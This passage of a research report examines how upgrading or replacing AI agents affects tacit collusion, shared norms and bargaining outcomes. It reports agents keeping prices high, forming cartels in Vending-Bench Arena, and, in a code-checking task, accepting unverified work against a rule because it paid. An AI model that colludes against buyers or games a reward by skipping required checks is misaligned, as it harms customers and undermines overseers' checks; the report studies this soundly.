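The followers kept their advantage because the leader rarely retaliated. After period 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. Under the demand formula, a Gemini seller earns about 0.167 at the average prices above. If both Gemini sellers had matched DeepSeek at 1.79 and the DeepSeek sellers had stayed there, each Gemini seller would have earned 0.178. Gemini sellers may have avoided a price war by not responding, but they may also have just stopped adjusting. In the price-leadership model, by contrast, leaders choose their most profitable price given how the followers behave.

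A seller that leads could still earn more than it would in a market with no leader. Converting Lee's index to profit gives about 0.11 per period for a seller in an all-DeepSeek market. In the mixed market, Gemini sellers earned 0.15 and DeepSeek sellers 0.19. If two of four DeepSeek owners switched to Gemini and the market ended up where Lee's mixed market did, all four would gain, and the two who had not switched would gain twice as much as the two who had. Buyers would pay more, because the average price would rise from 1.51 to 1.82.

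Keppo and colleagues use the word "leader" differently. Their larger model had steadier prices than the smaller one but charged less on average, both early and late in the run they describe. It also earned more in the end, unlike Lee's Gemini sellers. The two experiments therefore do not show that a more capable model will hold up the price at its own expense.

### When sellers choose quantities

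In a Cournot market, sellers decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises, so restraint means producing less than they would under competition. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) studied the effects of market composition by varying the sellers' sizes and decision rules, but they used GPT-4 for every language-model seller.

Two equal GPT-4 sellers produced so little that the average price ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level. With five sellers of unequal size, it was 12% to 32% above that level. The four largest restricted their output, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than it would have under competition and earned more than twice the profit. It could do this because its extra output barely affected the price, which the larger sellers were keeping high at their own expense.

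Deshpande and Jacobson then replaced the largest seller with a best-response agent, which chooses the output that would earn it the most this period if its rivals repeated their last output. The price moved closer to the competitive level, and it came very close when best-response agents ran the two largest sellers, which together had 60% of the market. The GPT-4 sellers also expanded their output towards competitive levels. The larger sellers had already tolerated overproduction by the smallest one. Each market was run only three times, but the results suggest that upgrading to a more aggressive agent damages an arrangement more when the seller is large.

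*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) did mix models from different vendors, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two sellers each chose how much of two products to make, and each had lower costs for a different product. Sellers in this market collude by each concentrating on one product and leaving the other to their rival. The study scored this division of the market from 0 (no more than under competition) to 4 (severe).

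Without any rules against collusion, pairs of the same model scored 2.80 to 3.20 and mixed pairs scored 2.93 to 3.60. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that mixing providers does not reliably disrupt collusion. Their market may make coordination between different models unusually easy, because the sellers can work out from the costs who should make what. Four sellers of similar kettles have no such obvious division and must find a common price by watching each other. The score measures how the sellers divide the market, so it does not show which of them earns more.

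An instruction not to collude lowered the average score here only from 3.10 to 3.02, and GPT-5 Mini pairs divided the market more when they had it. A similar instruction had lowered the prices of Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5 Mini sellers almost to cost, so owners cannot count on such an instruction working in every market.

### Why these results may not carry over to an upgrade

Lee's four models are close in scale and ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so they differ mainly in disposition. GPT's poor results and Gemini's high prices are therefore weak evidence of what would happen to sellers with less capable models or what a stronger model would do, respectively. Only Keppo and colleagues varied model size by itself, pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, and both are small by current standards.

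These groups also kept the same members throughout, and in Lee's markets Gemini raised prices mainly through its actions in the first 30 periods. A Gemini seller that replaced another agent in period 100 would arrive after the price had settled. If it received the record of past prices, it might continue at the current price and have no effect. If it opened at 3.00, as it does without a record, the incumbents might keep their prices unchanged and take its customers.

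A newcomer that prefers to undercut would have an easier start. Gemini and Claude incumbents in a settled market left about four in five new undercuts unanswered in the next period, so a small price cut could be profitable for some time. But those undercuts came from rivals that had been in the market from the beginning, and the incumbents might respond differently if one seller's behaviour suddenly changed.

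## What happens when a member is replaced after the arrangement has formed?

In the code-checking task described earlier, Cahyono waited until two agents had formed an arrangement and then replaced one of them. This is close to an upgrade, although Cahyono did not choose the new agent to be more capable.

### A rule that neither agent can follow

In each episode of this task, the agents may accept each other's work only on the basis of its complete log. A log is 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, but each agent can send the other only two messages of at most 200 characters, so the agents can comply only by rejecting the work.

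An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on whether the other agent did its task properly is correct, and 10 more if the other agent's verdict on its own work is correct. Most of the work is sound, so an agent that accepts it after reading only a short summary usually earns points. After each episode, the agents see their points and write private reflections, which stay in their memory along with the chat and the reasons they gave for their verdicts.

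Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) at the point where the arrangement had formed. In 36 of the 45 histories, the pair had started accepting without explicit agreement. The experiment had 1,325 runs, including the control groups.

DeepSeek pairs took about three episodes on average to form the arrangement, and Gemini pairs almost seven. Resuming the same history with and without a swap keeps such differences from hiding the swap's effect. The task also has a clear baseline, because 45 pairs that received no reward never accepted each other's work in 450 episodes.

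### Replacing one of the two agents

Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory and keeping its name. When the reward stopped at the same time as the replacement, the new agent never accepted unverified work. The incumbent still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The arrangement broke in every run because it needs both agents.

Q-learners lost almost all of their extra profit after rematching, because each had fitted its strategy to one partner. These language models had instead learned that a summary is good enough evidence, which they could apply with any partner. The newcomer's rejections still seem to have moved them part of the way back towards the rule, since with their old partners, after the reward stopped, GPT-6-Luna agents had accepted in 88% of verdicts and Gemini agents in 100%. Telling GPT-6-Luna incumbents that their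 partner was new made no difference. They still accepted in 73% of verdicts, and none of their 146 explanations mentioned the replacement.

If sellers behaved like this, the three kettle incumbents might hold their price for some time while an upgraded rival undercut them. But Cahyono's incumbents lost nothing by continuing to accept after the reward stopped, whereas a seller losing customers every day would have a strong reason to stop holding its price.

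The arrangement often re-formed when the reward continued. In the table, it counts as re-formed if both agents accepted in at least two of the next five episodes.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-formed with one agent replaced | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Re-formed with both agents replaced | 2 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Episodes in which both accepted, nobody replaced | 78% | 100% | 97% |
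| Episodes in which both accepted, one replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Episodes in which both accepted, both replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |

No pair resumed the arrangement in the first episode after the swap, because the newcomer always began by rejecting. Like any fresh agent, it then learned from its points that accepting benefited it. With GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, pairs that included an incumbent reached mutual acceptance sooner than pairs of fresh agents did. Fresh DeepSeek pairs formed the arrangement so quickly that an incumbent could not speed it up.

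The incumbent's influence on the newcomer was limited. Gemini newcomers accepted in 49% of their verdicts, compared with 22% for agents in fresh pairs. For GPT-6-Luna, it was 40% compared with 31%, and the difference was not consistent across histories. Much of the incumbent's effect seems to have come from the fact that it already accepted, so only the newcomer still had to learn to.

Cahyono also brought in newcomers running a different model, again with the reward continuing. The arrangement re-formed in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 runs with the same mix of models but two new agents. It also re-formed clearly sooner in the two of six model combinations that paired DeepSeek with Gemini.

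Whether the arrangement re-formed depended largely on the newcomer's model. With a GPT-6-Luna incumbent, it re-formed in 12 of 15 runs when the newcomer was a DeepSeek agent but in only 6 of 15 when it was a Gemini agent. The GPT-6-Luna incumbent accepted in only 36% of verdicts alongside a Gemini newcomer, about half its rate alongside a newcomer of its own model. An owner who switches vendors might therefore revive an old arrangement or weaken it further, depending on how readily the new model adopts it.

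### What ended the arrangement

Both agents usually kept accepting after the rewards stopped. Even when a notice at the start of every episode said that rewards had ended, both accepted in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek and 97% with Gemini.

A penalty of 10 points for each unverified acceptance also had little effect, leaving the rates at 66%, 100% and 98%. The penalty only cancelled the 10 points that an agent earns by correctly accepting sound work, so a larger one might have done more. When an audit message explained which rule the agent had broken, the rate fell to 19% with GPT-6-Luna but only to 82% with DeepSeek and 86% with Gemini.

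Two changes ended the arrangement in all three models. One was wiping both agents' memories as the reward stopped, which worked in every history. The other was repairing the channel so that complete logs could get through. Cahyono then planted faulty work to see whether agents that had been accepting summaries would still let it pass. They accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases.

The agents had evidently not learned to accept everything their partner sent. In a separate pilot, GPT-6-Luna agents never lied to an auditor to protect their partner, and when the partner admitted that its work might be wrong, they accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases. An arrangement can therefore persist through a change of partner and still be narrow, which makes it hard to detect with tests for general dishonesty.

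### What a new model inherits

After the reward had stopped, Cahyono tried deleting the past chat, the private reflections or the reasons given with verdicts from both agents' memories. Deleting one of these usually left the arrangement in place.

| Share of episodes in which both agents accepted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full memory | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Without private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
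| Without verdict reasons | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Without past chat | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini pairs that had made an explicit agreement were barely affected by losing the chat, probably because they had restated the agreement elsewhere in memory. This comparison is based on five pairs with an agreement and ten without.

The length of an agent's memory can matter too. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only their last two episodes abandoned the arrangement as soon as the reward stopped. Those that remembered five episodes continued for a while, then stopped as the rewarded episodes passed out of memory. Those that remembered their full history were still accepting at the same rate ten episodes later.

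Suppose that the owner of a kettle shop installs a new model and gives it the old agent's complete log. In the closest branch of Cahyono's experiment, every agent kept its full memory and the arrangement continued almost unchanged, but the model also stayed the same. The table shows that DeepSeek continued the arrangement from a record without chat while GPT-6-Luna stopped, so a new model may respond differently to a log than its predecessor did. No branch tested a new model with an old log, but in Luo and colleagues' experiment, GPT5-mini earned higher profits when it received a history of play against a collusive Q-learner, which suggests that a record can influence a model that had no part in creating it.

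Many owners would give the replacement a summary or only the most recent entries. Cahyono's agents kept full transcripts, so we don't know how well a summary would preserve an arrangement. Agents can hand down advice in a much shorter form, though. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a game by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve agents decide how much to give one another. The better-performing half survive each game, and the agents that replace the others read the survivors' advice and scores before writing a one-sentence strategy.

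The replacements in that game had the explicit goal of finishing with as many units as possible, and Cahyono's newcomers could see how many points each verdict earned. Many real agents have less to learn from. *In Search of Machine Normativity* gives the example of a purchasing agent whose only instruction is to "get a good deal". Without a score, a newcomer might take much longer to discover that it benefits from following the old arrangement.

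### Why the market pilots failed

Cahyono also tried to save and resume histories in two simulated markets, with GPT-6-Luna running the agents, but could not draw conclusions from either. In one, the two-seller logit market, prices settled near the monopoly level in three of five runs. Cahyono continued each of those three runs for ten more periods. Prices stayed near the monopoly level in all 30 periods when both sellers remained, in 9 of 30 after Cahyono replaced one seller, and in 1 of 30 after replacing both.

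These figures are weak evidence that replacement restores competition, because the new sellers opened above the monopoly price, close to a price ceiling they had been shown. New agents in this market do not begin by competing, so a departure from the old price is not a reliable sign that restraint has ended. Buyers may even have been worse off after the replacement.

In the other pilot, an auction with five buyers and five sellers, prices did not move. Sellers with wiped memories read the public record of past trades and matched the last price. An upgraded agent could also learn an arrangement from public prices, without receiving any private log. But this auction could not show whether sellers would keep to the arrangement when they could gain by undercutting, because undercutting brought them no extra sales.

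### Newcomers in larger groups

One refusal is enough to end an arrangement between two agents, but in a larger group the incumbents can outnumber the newcomer and may get it to conform. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tested this with twelve language-model agents that played in groups of four. In every round, each agent received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a group fund, which grew by 60% before the group shared it equally. Each contributed token therefore returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group gained from contributions, but each agent would have earned more by keeping its own tokens.

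After 10 or 20 rounds, Muralidharan and colleagues replaced four randomly chosen agents with new ones whose prompts set the proper contribution at half the community's current norm. The newcomers gave less at first. The gap nearly closed within five rounds when they arrived in round 20, but some of it remained when they arrived in round 10. The researchers suggest that an older norm is more resilient. Recovery was strongest when the agents could talk before contributing, but sellers in a tacit arrangement cannot talk to each other.

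These newcomers were fairly easy to absorb. They started with a lower standard but could revise it every round. All the agents ran on small models. The researchers also asked every agent in each round what it thought others would and should contribute, and asking this alone raised contributions.

A newcomer told to be selfish did more damage in an older experiment. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim, in which agents share a resource, such as a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, so five agents can take 10 tons each without depleting the lake. Four agents running GPT-4o, the best-performing model tested, had three months to settle on a sustainable catch. A fifth agent then joined without seeing the history, under instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare.

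Across three scenarios with five runs each, the resource lasted the full twelve months in 8 runs (53%) without a newcomer and 5 runs (33%) with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The average agent's total catch fell from 66 units to 35, and an equality index on which 100 means equal shares fell from 94 to 72. Part of the drop in equality may be due to the three months the newcomer missed.

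Some groups did restrain the newcomer. In one run, it took a large catch in its first month, then reduced its later catches after the others discussed this with it. The newcomer was an extra member with a different disposition, so the experiment does not show what a more capable replacement would do. Such an agent might see sooner that overfishing would also reduce its own long-run catch.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

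The incumbents may also adapt to the newcomer. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this using a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024). Two randomly paired agents each pick a letter, and both gain 100 points if they match or lose 50 if they don't. Once a whole population had settled on one of two letters, the researchers introduced agents that always picked the other.

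The share of committed agents needed to convert the population varied widely by model. With Llama-3-70B, 2% was enough in one case, which is a single agent in a population of 48. With Llama-2-70b-Chat, it could take 67%. Llama-3.1-70B populations abandoned one letter without any committed agents because the model was so strongly biased toward the other. An arrangement can therefore look stable while one model runs it and collapse when a different model takes over.

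A single agent can overturn a convention only if it never gives in. The ordinary agents in this game usually switched letters after a mismatch, and a newcomer that did the same would soon conform. An upgrade that makes an agent more adaptable may therefore make it less likely to overturn a convention, while a crude agent with a fixed rule could force all the others to change.

*Indirect tipping*, a follow-up by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), measured how large a committed group would have to be to replace each of eight conventions with each of the others. The size needed depended heavily on the direction of change. In DeepSeek populations, a committed group of 3% could move everyone from one convention to another, but moving them back took more than 63%.

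An indirect change is sometimes easier than a direct one. A population that resists a switch from A to B may accept a switch to C and then move easily from C to B. Fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate step required less total commitment than the direct change, but a few allowed a change that could not happen directly.

A committed minority can also dislodge a convention by briefly promoting an alternative. In one example with the Qwen model, a minority of 14% briefly promoted a third convention and then switched to its target, which would have required 17% to establish directly. When a minority promoted the third convention for too long, the population could settle on it instead. If an upgraded agent behaves oddly in its first weeks, the group may therefore adopt a convention that nobody intended, even if the agent later conforms.

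Flint and colleagues warn that newly released models joining a population of agents could change these thresholds and create new weaknesses. Each population they tested ran on a single model, and their thresholds apply to large groups. In small groups, the outcome can vary a lot from run to run, so we cannot use the thresholds to predict whether one kettle seller, as 25% of its market, could get the other three to switch. All the conventions in these games also pay equally well, whereas sellers have a reason to prefer some prices to others. If an upgraded agent tried to lower the price, the incumbents would have to give up profit to follow it.

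### When a better partner makes the team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which the replacement was more capable, but its partner was human. Online workers sorted 150 objects with an AI assistant called Marvin. For each object, the worker could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if right and lost 16 cents if wrong, or work out the answer alone and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would only break even. To do better, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on every blue square.

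Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Teams did better if the new version made no new kinds of error. But if it failed on objects the old version got right, they did worse than teams that kept the less accurate version, because the workers still relied on what they had learned about it.

A worker with outdated expectations can earn less than one with no expectations at all. A worker who knows exactly where the old version fails earns 3.2 cents per object on average. If all of the new version's errors fall on objects where the worker has learned to trust Marvin, those earnings drop to 0.2 cents. Someone who knew nothing about Marvin and accepted every answer would then earn 1 cent. An incumbent agent may suffer in the same way if it expects an upgraded agent to match price cuts as the old version did, and the upgraded agent does not. The comparison is limited because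 Marvin had no interests of its own and could not profit from the worker's mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how often a retrained model stays correct on cases the old one got right. One model for predicting hospital deaths improved substantially with more training data, but was correct on only 40% of those cases. They therefore added a penalty for new errors to the training objective. This preserved more of the old model's correct answers, at first with little loss of accuracy, though very high compatibility reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 4% for some users and 60% for another.

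A developer could apply a similar penalty to a pricing agent, so that each new version responds to rivals much as the old one did. The penalty would protect the incumbents from surprises, but it would also preserve high prices if the old version was helping to maintain them.

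## Does the side with the stronger model get better terms?

If an arrangement re-forms after an upgrade, the upgraded side may get a larger share of the gains. Bargaining experiments test this more directly than pricing markets do, because two agents must agree on one price and researchers can give them unequal models. In most of these experiments, the agents have not dealt with each other before and make only one deal, so the results suggest what terms an upgraded agent could get in a new arrangement but do not show what happens when agents renegotiate an old one.

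### A market in an office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) studied AI agents trading real goods for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about belongings they might sell and things they might buy. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and traded with the others on Slack, without checking back with anyone. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

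Anthropic ran four versions in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented every employee. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees didn't know which model represented them.

For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12, or an eighth of the mean price of $20. Opus users also closed about two more deals each. One seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

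When an Opus seller dealt with a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Bargaining probably explains only part of the $5.55 gap. The agents chose which deals to pursue, so the two averages may cover different goods. For the same item, Haiku buyers paid only $2.45 more.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews.

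### When the weaker side does not notice

Anthropic asked participants to rate each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily be due to chance.

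An agent or its owner will contest an arrangement only after noticing that the terms have got worse. In the kettle market, sellers can see a rival's posted price fall. In a private negotiation, a buyer sees the price it paid but not the price a better agent would have paid, so it has no reason to retaliate, look for another supplier or upgrade its own agent. The arrangement can re-form on worse terms without a price war or other visible conflict.

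Even a buyer that keeps records may need a long time to detect the change. Suppose it used to pay $20 on average, with a standard deviation of $10, and its supplier's upgrade raises the average by $2.45. The buyer would need about 67 purchases after the upgrade before the increase was twice the standard error, a common threshold for telling a real change from chance.

Regular trading partners are better placed to notice worse terms than Anthropic's employees were. A firm that buys the same part every week at a steady price would see a 12% increase at once, whereas the employees were selling one-off belongings with no price history. Anthropic also surveyed only the people, and an agent with a record of its past deals might notice a change that its owner misses.

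### Changing one side's model

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, changed one side's model at a time in simulated negotiations over a supply contract. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, with 240 negotiations for each pairing.

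| Seller | Buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Buyer's share | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $777 | $655 | 41.9% | 2.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 | 35.2% | 2.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 | 52.3% | 2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 | 37.9% | 2.68 |

(The share is an average over individual deals, so it differs a little from the ratio of the average profits.)

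If both sides start with GPT-5-mini and the seller upgrades, the seller gains $154 and the buyer loses $93. If the buyer upgrades instead, it gains $169 and the seller loses $97. In both cases, more than half of the upgraded side's gain comes out of the other side's profit. The rest comes from contracts that fit demand better.

If the buyer also upgrades after its seller does, it recovers about half of its loss and earns $607, still less than the $655 it earned when both had the weaker model. The seller earns $149 more than it did then. Two upgrades that leave the sides equally capable can therefore still change the terms, although the buyer's differences here are under $50 and could be due to chance. The differences between the two mixed pairings, about $250 for sellers and $260 for buyers, are much too large to be due to chance.

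Mixing the models did not reduce the pair's combined profit. Mixed pairs earned 96.8% of the maximum and matched pairs earned 96.1%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Liang and Xu attribute GPT-5.2's advantage to its willingness to wait. When each model sold to the other, GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini. This explanation fits GPT-5.2's results as a seller better than its results as a buyer, because it got its best terms as a buyer in the shortest negotiations in the table. GPT-5-mini may give in early when it sells.

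In the earlier Nash bargaining example, an upgraded seller got a larger share because the upgrade raised what it would get without a deal. Here a failed negotiation leaves both sides with nothing, whichever models they use, so the shift comes entirely from how the models bargain.

The discount factors in the prompts mattered more than the models. In these GPT pairings, buyers got about 67% of the profit when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, but about 26% when the factors were reversed. The gap was about 40 percentage points, compared with 17 between the best and worst combinations of models. As in the pricing experiments, rewriting the prompt during an upgrade could matter more than the new model.

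### Model size and the seller's advantage

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller discounts as sellers, against one another and against DeepSeek-R1.

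The seller's model had more influence on the price than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points across buyer models. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, it varied by 14.9 points across seller models. Compared with negotiations between two DeepSeek-R1 agents, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, while sellers with weaker models received 7% to 14% less. These last figures cover only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and the average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates them.

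The supply contracts show a weaker form of the same pattern. Changing the seller's model alone moved the buyer's share by 7 to 14 points, and changing the buyer's model alone moved it by 3 to 10. In Anthropic's market, buyers and sellers benefited almost equally from a stronger model. Private information does not explain the seller's advantage, because the seller held it in Zhu and colleagues' experiment and the buyer held it in Liang and Xu's.

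*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) disputes that better models bargain better at all. In the study, four small OpenAI models negotiated the price of a house, with the seller unwilling to accept less than $225,000 and the buyer unwilling to pay more than $235,000. But each model negotiated only with itself. If a stronger model pushes harder in both roles, its efforts cancel out, and the final price does not show how it would do against a weaker model.

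Their experiment is better evidence on whether models take advantage of a strong bargaining position. When the researchers gave one side a better alternative to a deal or less time pressure, most of the models failed to adjust. An upgraded agent that would do well without a deal may therefore fail to ask for the larger share that bargaining theory predicts.

Better prediction may not help either. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports an experiment in which only the seller learned what the buyer cared about most. This raised the buyer's payoff and slightly lowered the seller's, because the seller used the information to accommodate the buyer and got nothing in return.

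### Bargaining styles

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the TERMS-Bench benchmark, in which 13 language models each negotiated 1,800 times with a scripted counterpart. The models were sorted into five styles, which included making an ambitious first offer and holding to it, starting ambitiously and then giving way, and accepting quickly. The counterpart came in six types, including an aggressive one and an erratic one, and each model stayed in the same style category against all six.

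An upgrade may therefore replace one predictable partner with another. Incumbents that had learned how long the old model would hold out would need to learn this for the new one, but that knowledge should stay useful until the next upgrade. The benchmark does not test this, because its counterpart follows a fixed script and cannot learn.

A newer version of a model does not always bargain better. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the available gains, and its successor, Opus 4.7, captured 66%. For OpenAI's models, the share rose from 53% with GPT-5.4 to 61% with GPT-5.5.

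When the sides use different vendors' models, a model's negotiating style can outweigh its capability. In Liang and Xu's experiment, Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, achieved 98.7% of the possible combined profit when it negotiated with itself, compared with 94.0% for GPT-5-mini. But Qwen3-Max sold too cheaply. Against a GPT-5.2 buyer, it earned $467 as the seller, while GPT-5-mini earned $680. A seller that switched from GPT-5-mini to Qwen3-Max would therefore lose about $210 per deal with that buyer, even though Qwen3-Max is better at finding efficient contracts.

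Google's Gemini-3-Pro did best against other vendors' flagships, taking 67% of the profit as a buyer and 48% as a seller. It typically asked for more than 80% of it in its first offer. In the mixed pricing markets described earlier, a smaller Gemini model earned less than the rivals that benefited from its high prices, so success in one kind of market may not carry over to another.

Vendors can also decide how hard their models should bargain. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. A future version could be more capable than its predecessor and still ask for less.

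### Transfers and losses to both sides

When a seller gets $3 more for the same item, the buyer pays $3 more. This is a transfer, and it leaves their combined gain unchanged. A failed deal, a costly delay or a badly chosen quantity reduces the combined gain, so both sides could be better off without it.

When one side loses money on a deal, the loss can be mostly a transfer to the other side. In one of Liang and Xu's examples, a seller offered 45 units for $900 although they cost $1,350 to make, a loss of $450. If the buyer had low demand, it could expect a profit of about $1,380 from this offer, so the combined profit would be about $930, close to the maximum of $960. The weakest tier of models agreed to loss-making contracts in 19% of deals, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the flagships in none. Upgrading a weak agent may therefore stop it from giving money away but add little to the combined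 profit.

The agents in that experiment lost little to failed deals, because they reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. They potentially lost much more to delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with the 1.25 predicted by theory, and lost about a third of the possible value under the discount factors in the prompts. The actual loss depends on how long a round takes. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, but if a manager has to approve each one, a few extra rounds could take weeks.

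A stronger agent can add to this loss by holding out. After discounting, 81.5% of the possible value remained when GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, but only 74.7% when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini.

An agent that bargains hard can also lose deals. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's o3 was the best at moving prices in its favor, but it closed fewer deals than average and earned less in total than GPT-4.1. Some of the deals it missed were not worth making, because one of the five budgets was too low to cover the seller's cost. By contrast, some weaker buyers kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its final price, until the negotiation reached its 30-round limit.

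### Dealing with the same partner again

Two sides that expect to deal again have more to consider than the price of one deal. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) tests only one-shot games and lists repeated relationships and reputation as conditions that could make renegotiable contracts useful. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) has the same agents negotiate a series of games, so trust formed in one can influence the next. Researchers could study an upgrade by replacing one agent's model partway through such a series and comparing the terms before and after.

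Small disadvantages can add up over a series of deals. In another part of TERMS-Bench, each model ran a business with operating costs and kept its cash and its beliefs about suppliers from one negotiation to the next. The five strongest models survived every session and finished with $380 to $443 on average. GPT-4o-mini finished with about $21 and went bankrupt in half of its sessions. Each model had only a few sessions, so the exact survival rates are uncertain.

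If the weaker side went bankrupt, a stronger trading partner that depended on its business would suffer too. So an upgraded agent that expects to deal with the same partner again has a reason, absent in a one-off sale, to leave that partner enough profit to survive.

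## Do newer model versions cooperate more or less than older ones?

Cooperation rose and fell from one new model to the next in the longest series of comparable tests, which comes from Vending-Bench Arena, where AI agents run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, ran the tests during 2026. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games in July, while its successor, Opus 5.5, joined none in four games in September. Upgrading often means moving to a newer version of the same vendor's model, so a steady trend in either direction would help incumbents guess what to expect from a rival's upgrade.

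### How the vending machines compete

The Arena extends Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a single-player test in which an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers online, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Andon Labs tells the agent to maximise profit and scores it only on its bank balance at the end of the year.

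In the Arena, all the agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score. According to TechFeed, the agents in the July round knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine.

Because the agents can email each other, most of the arrangements Andon Labs describes are explicit rather than tacit. All the agents in a game also start together, so none of them joins an existing arrangement. The Arena is therefore best read as evidence of how inclined each version is to cooperate.

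The Arena's rules give agents strong reasons to break an agreement. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) notes that customers there almost always pick the cheapest option. Cutting a price by one cent can therefore win most of the customers, whereas in the logit pricing market it raises a product's weight by only 4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 undercut its Arena rivals by exactly one cent.

In the games with Claude Mythos Preview, Andon Labs also threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's safety report on that model. This threat makes an agent's profit rank matter. A cartel that raises everyone's profit equally doesn't change the ranking, but cheating on it can improve the cheater's rank.

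### Five rounds in eight months

| Round (2026) | Models | Price agreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 organised one |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 took part, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started all of them, Opus 4.8 accepted some, GPT-5.5 accepted none |
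| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 took part in every game, and all three models broke agreements |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

Accounts of the February round differ. Claude World, a fan site, reports that Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions only one rival and the price of water. Both could be right, because Opus 4.6 may have recruited its rivals one at a time. Inc. quotes a message in which the model told one competitor about its existing dealings with GPT-5.2's agent.

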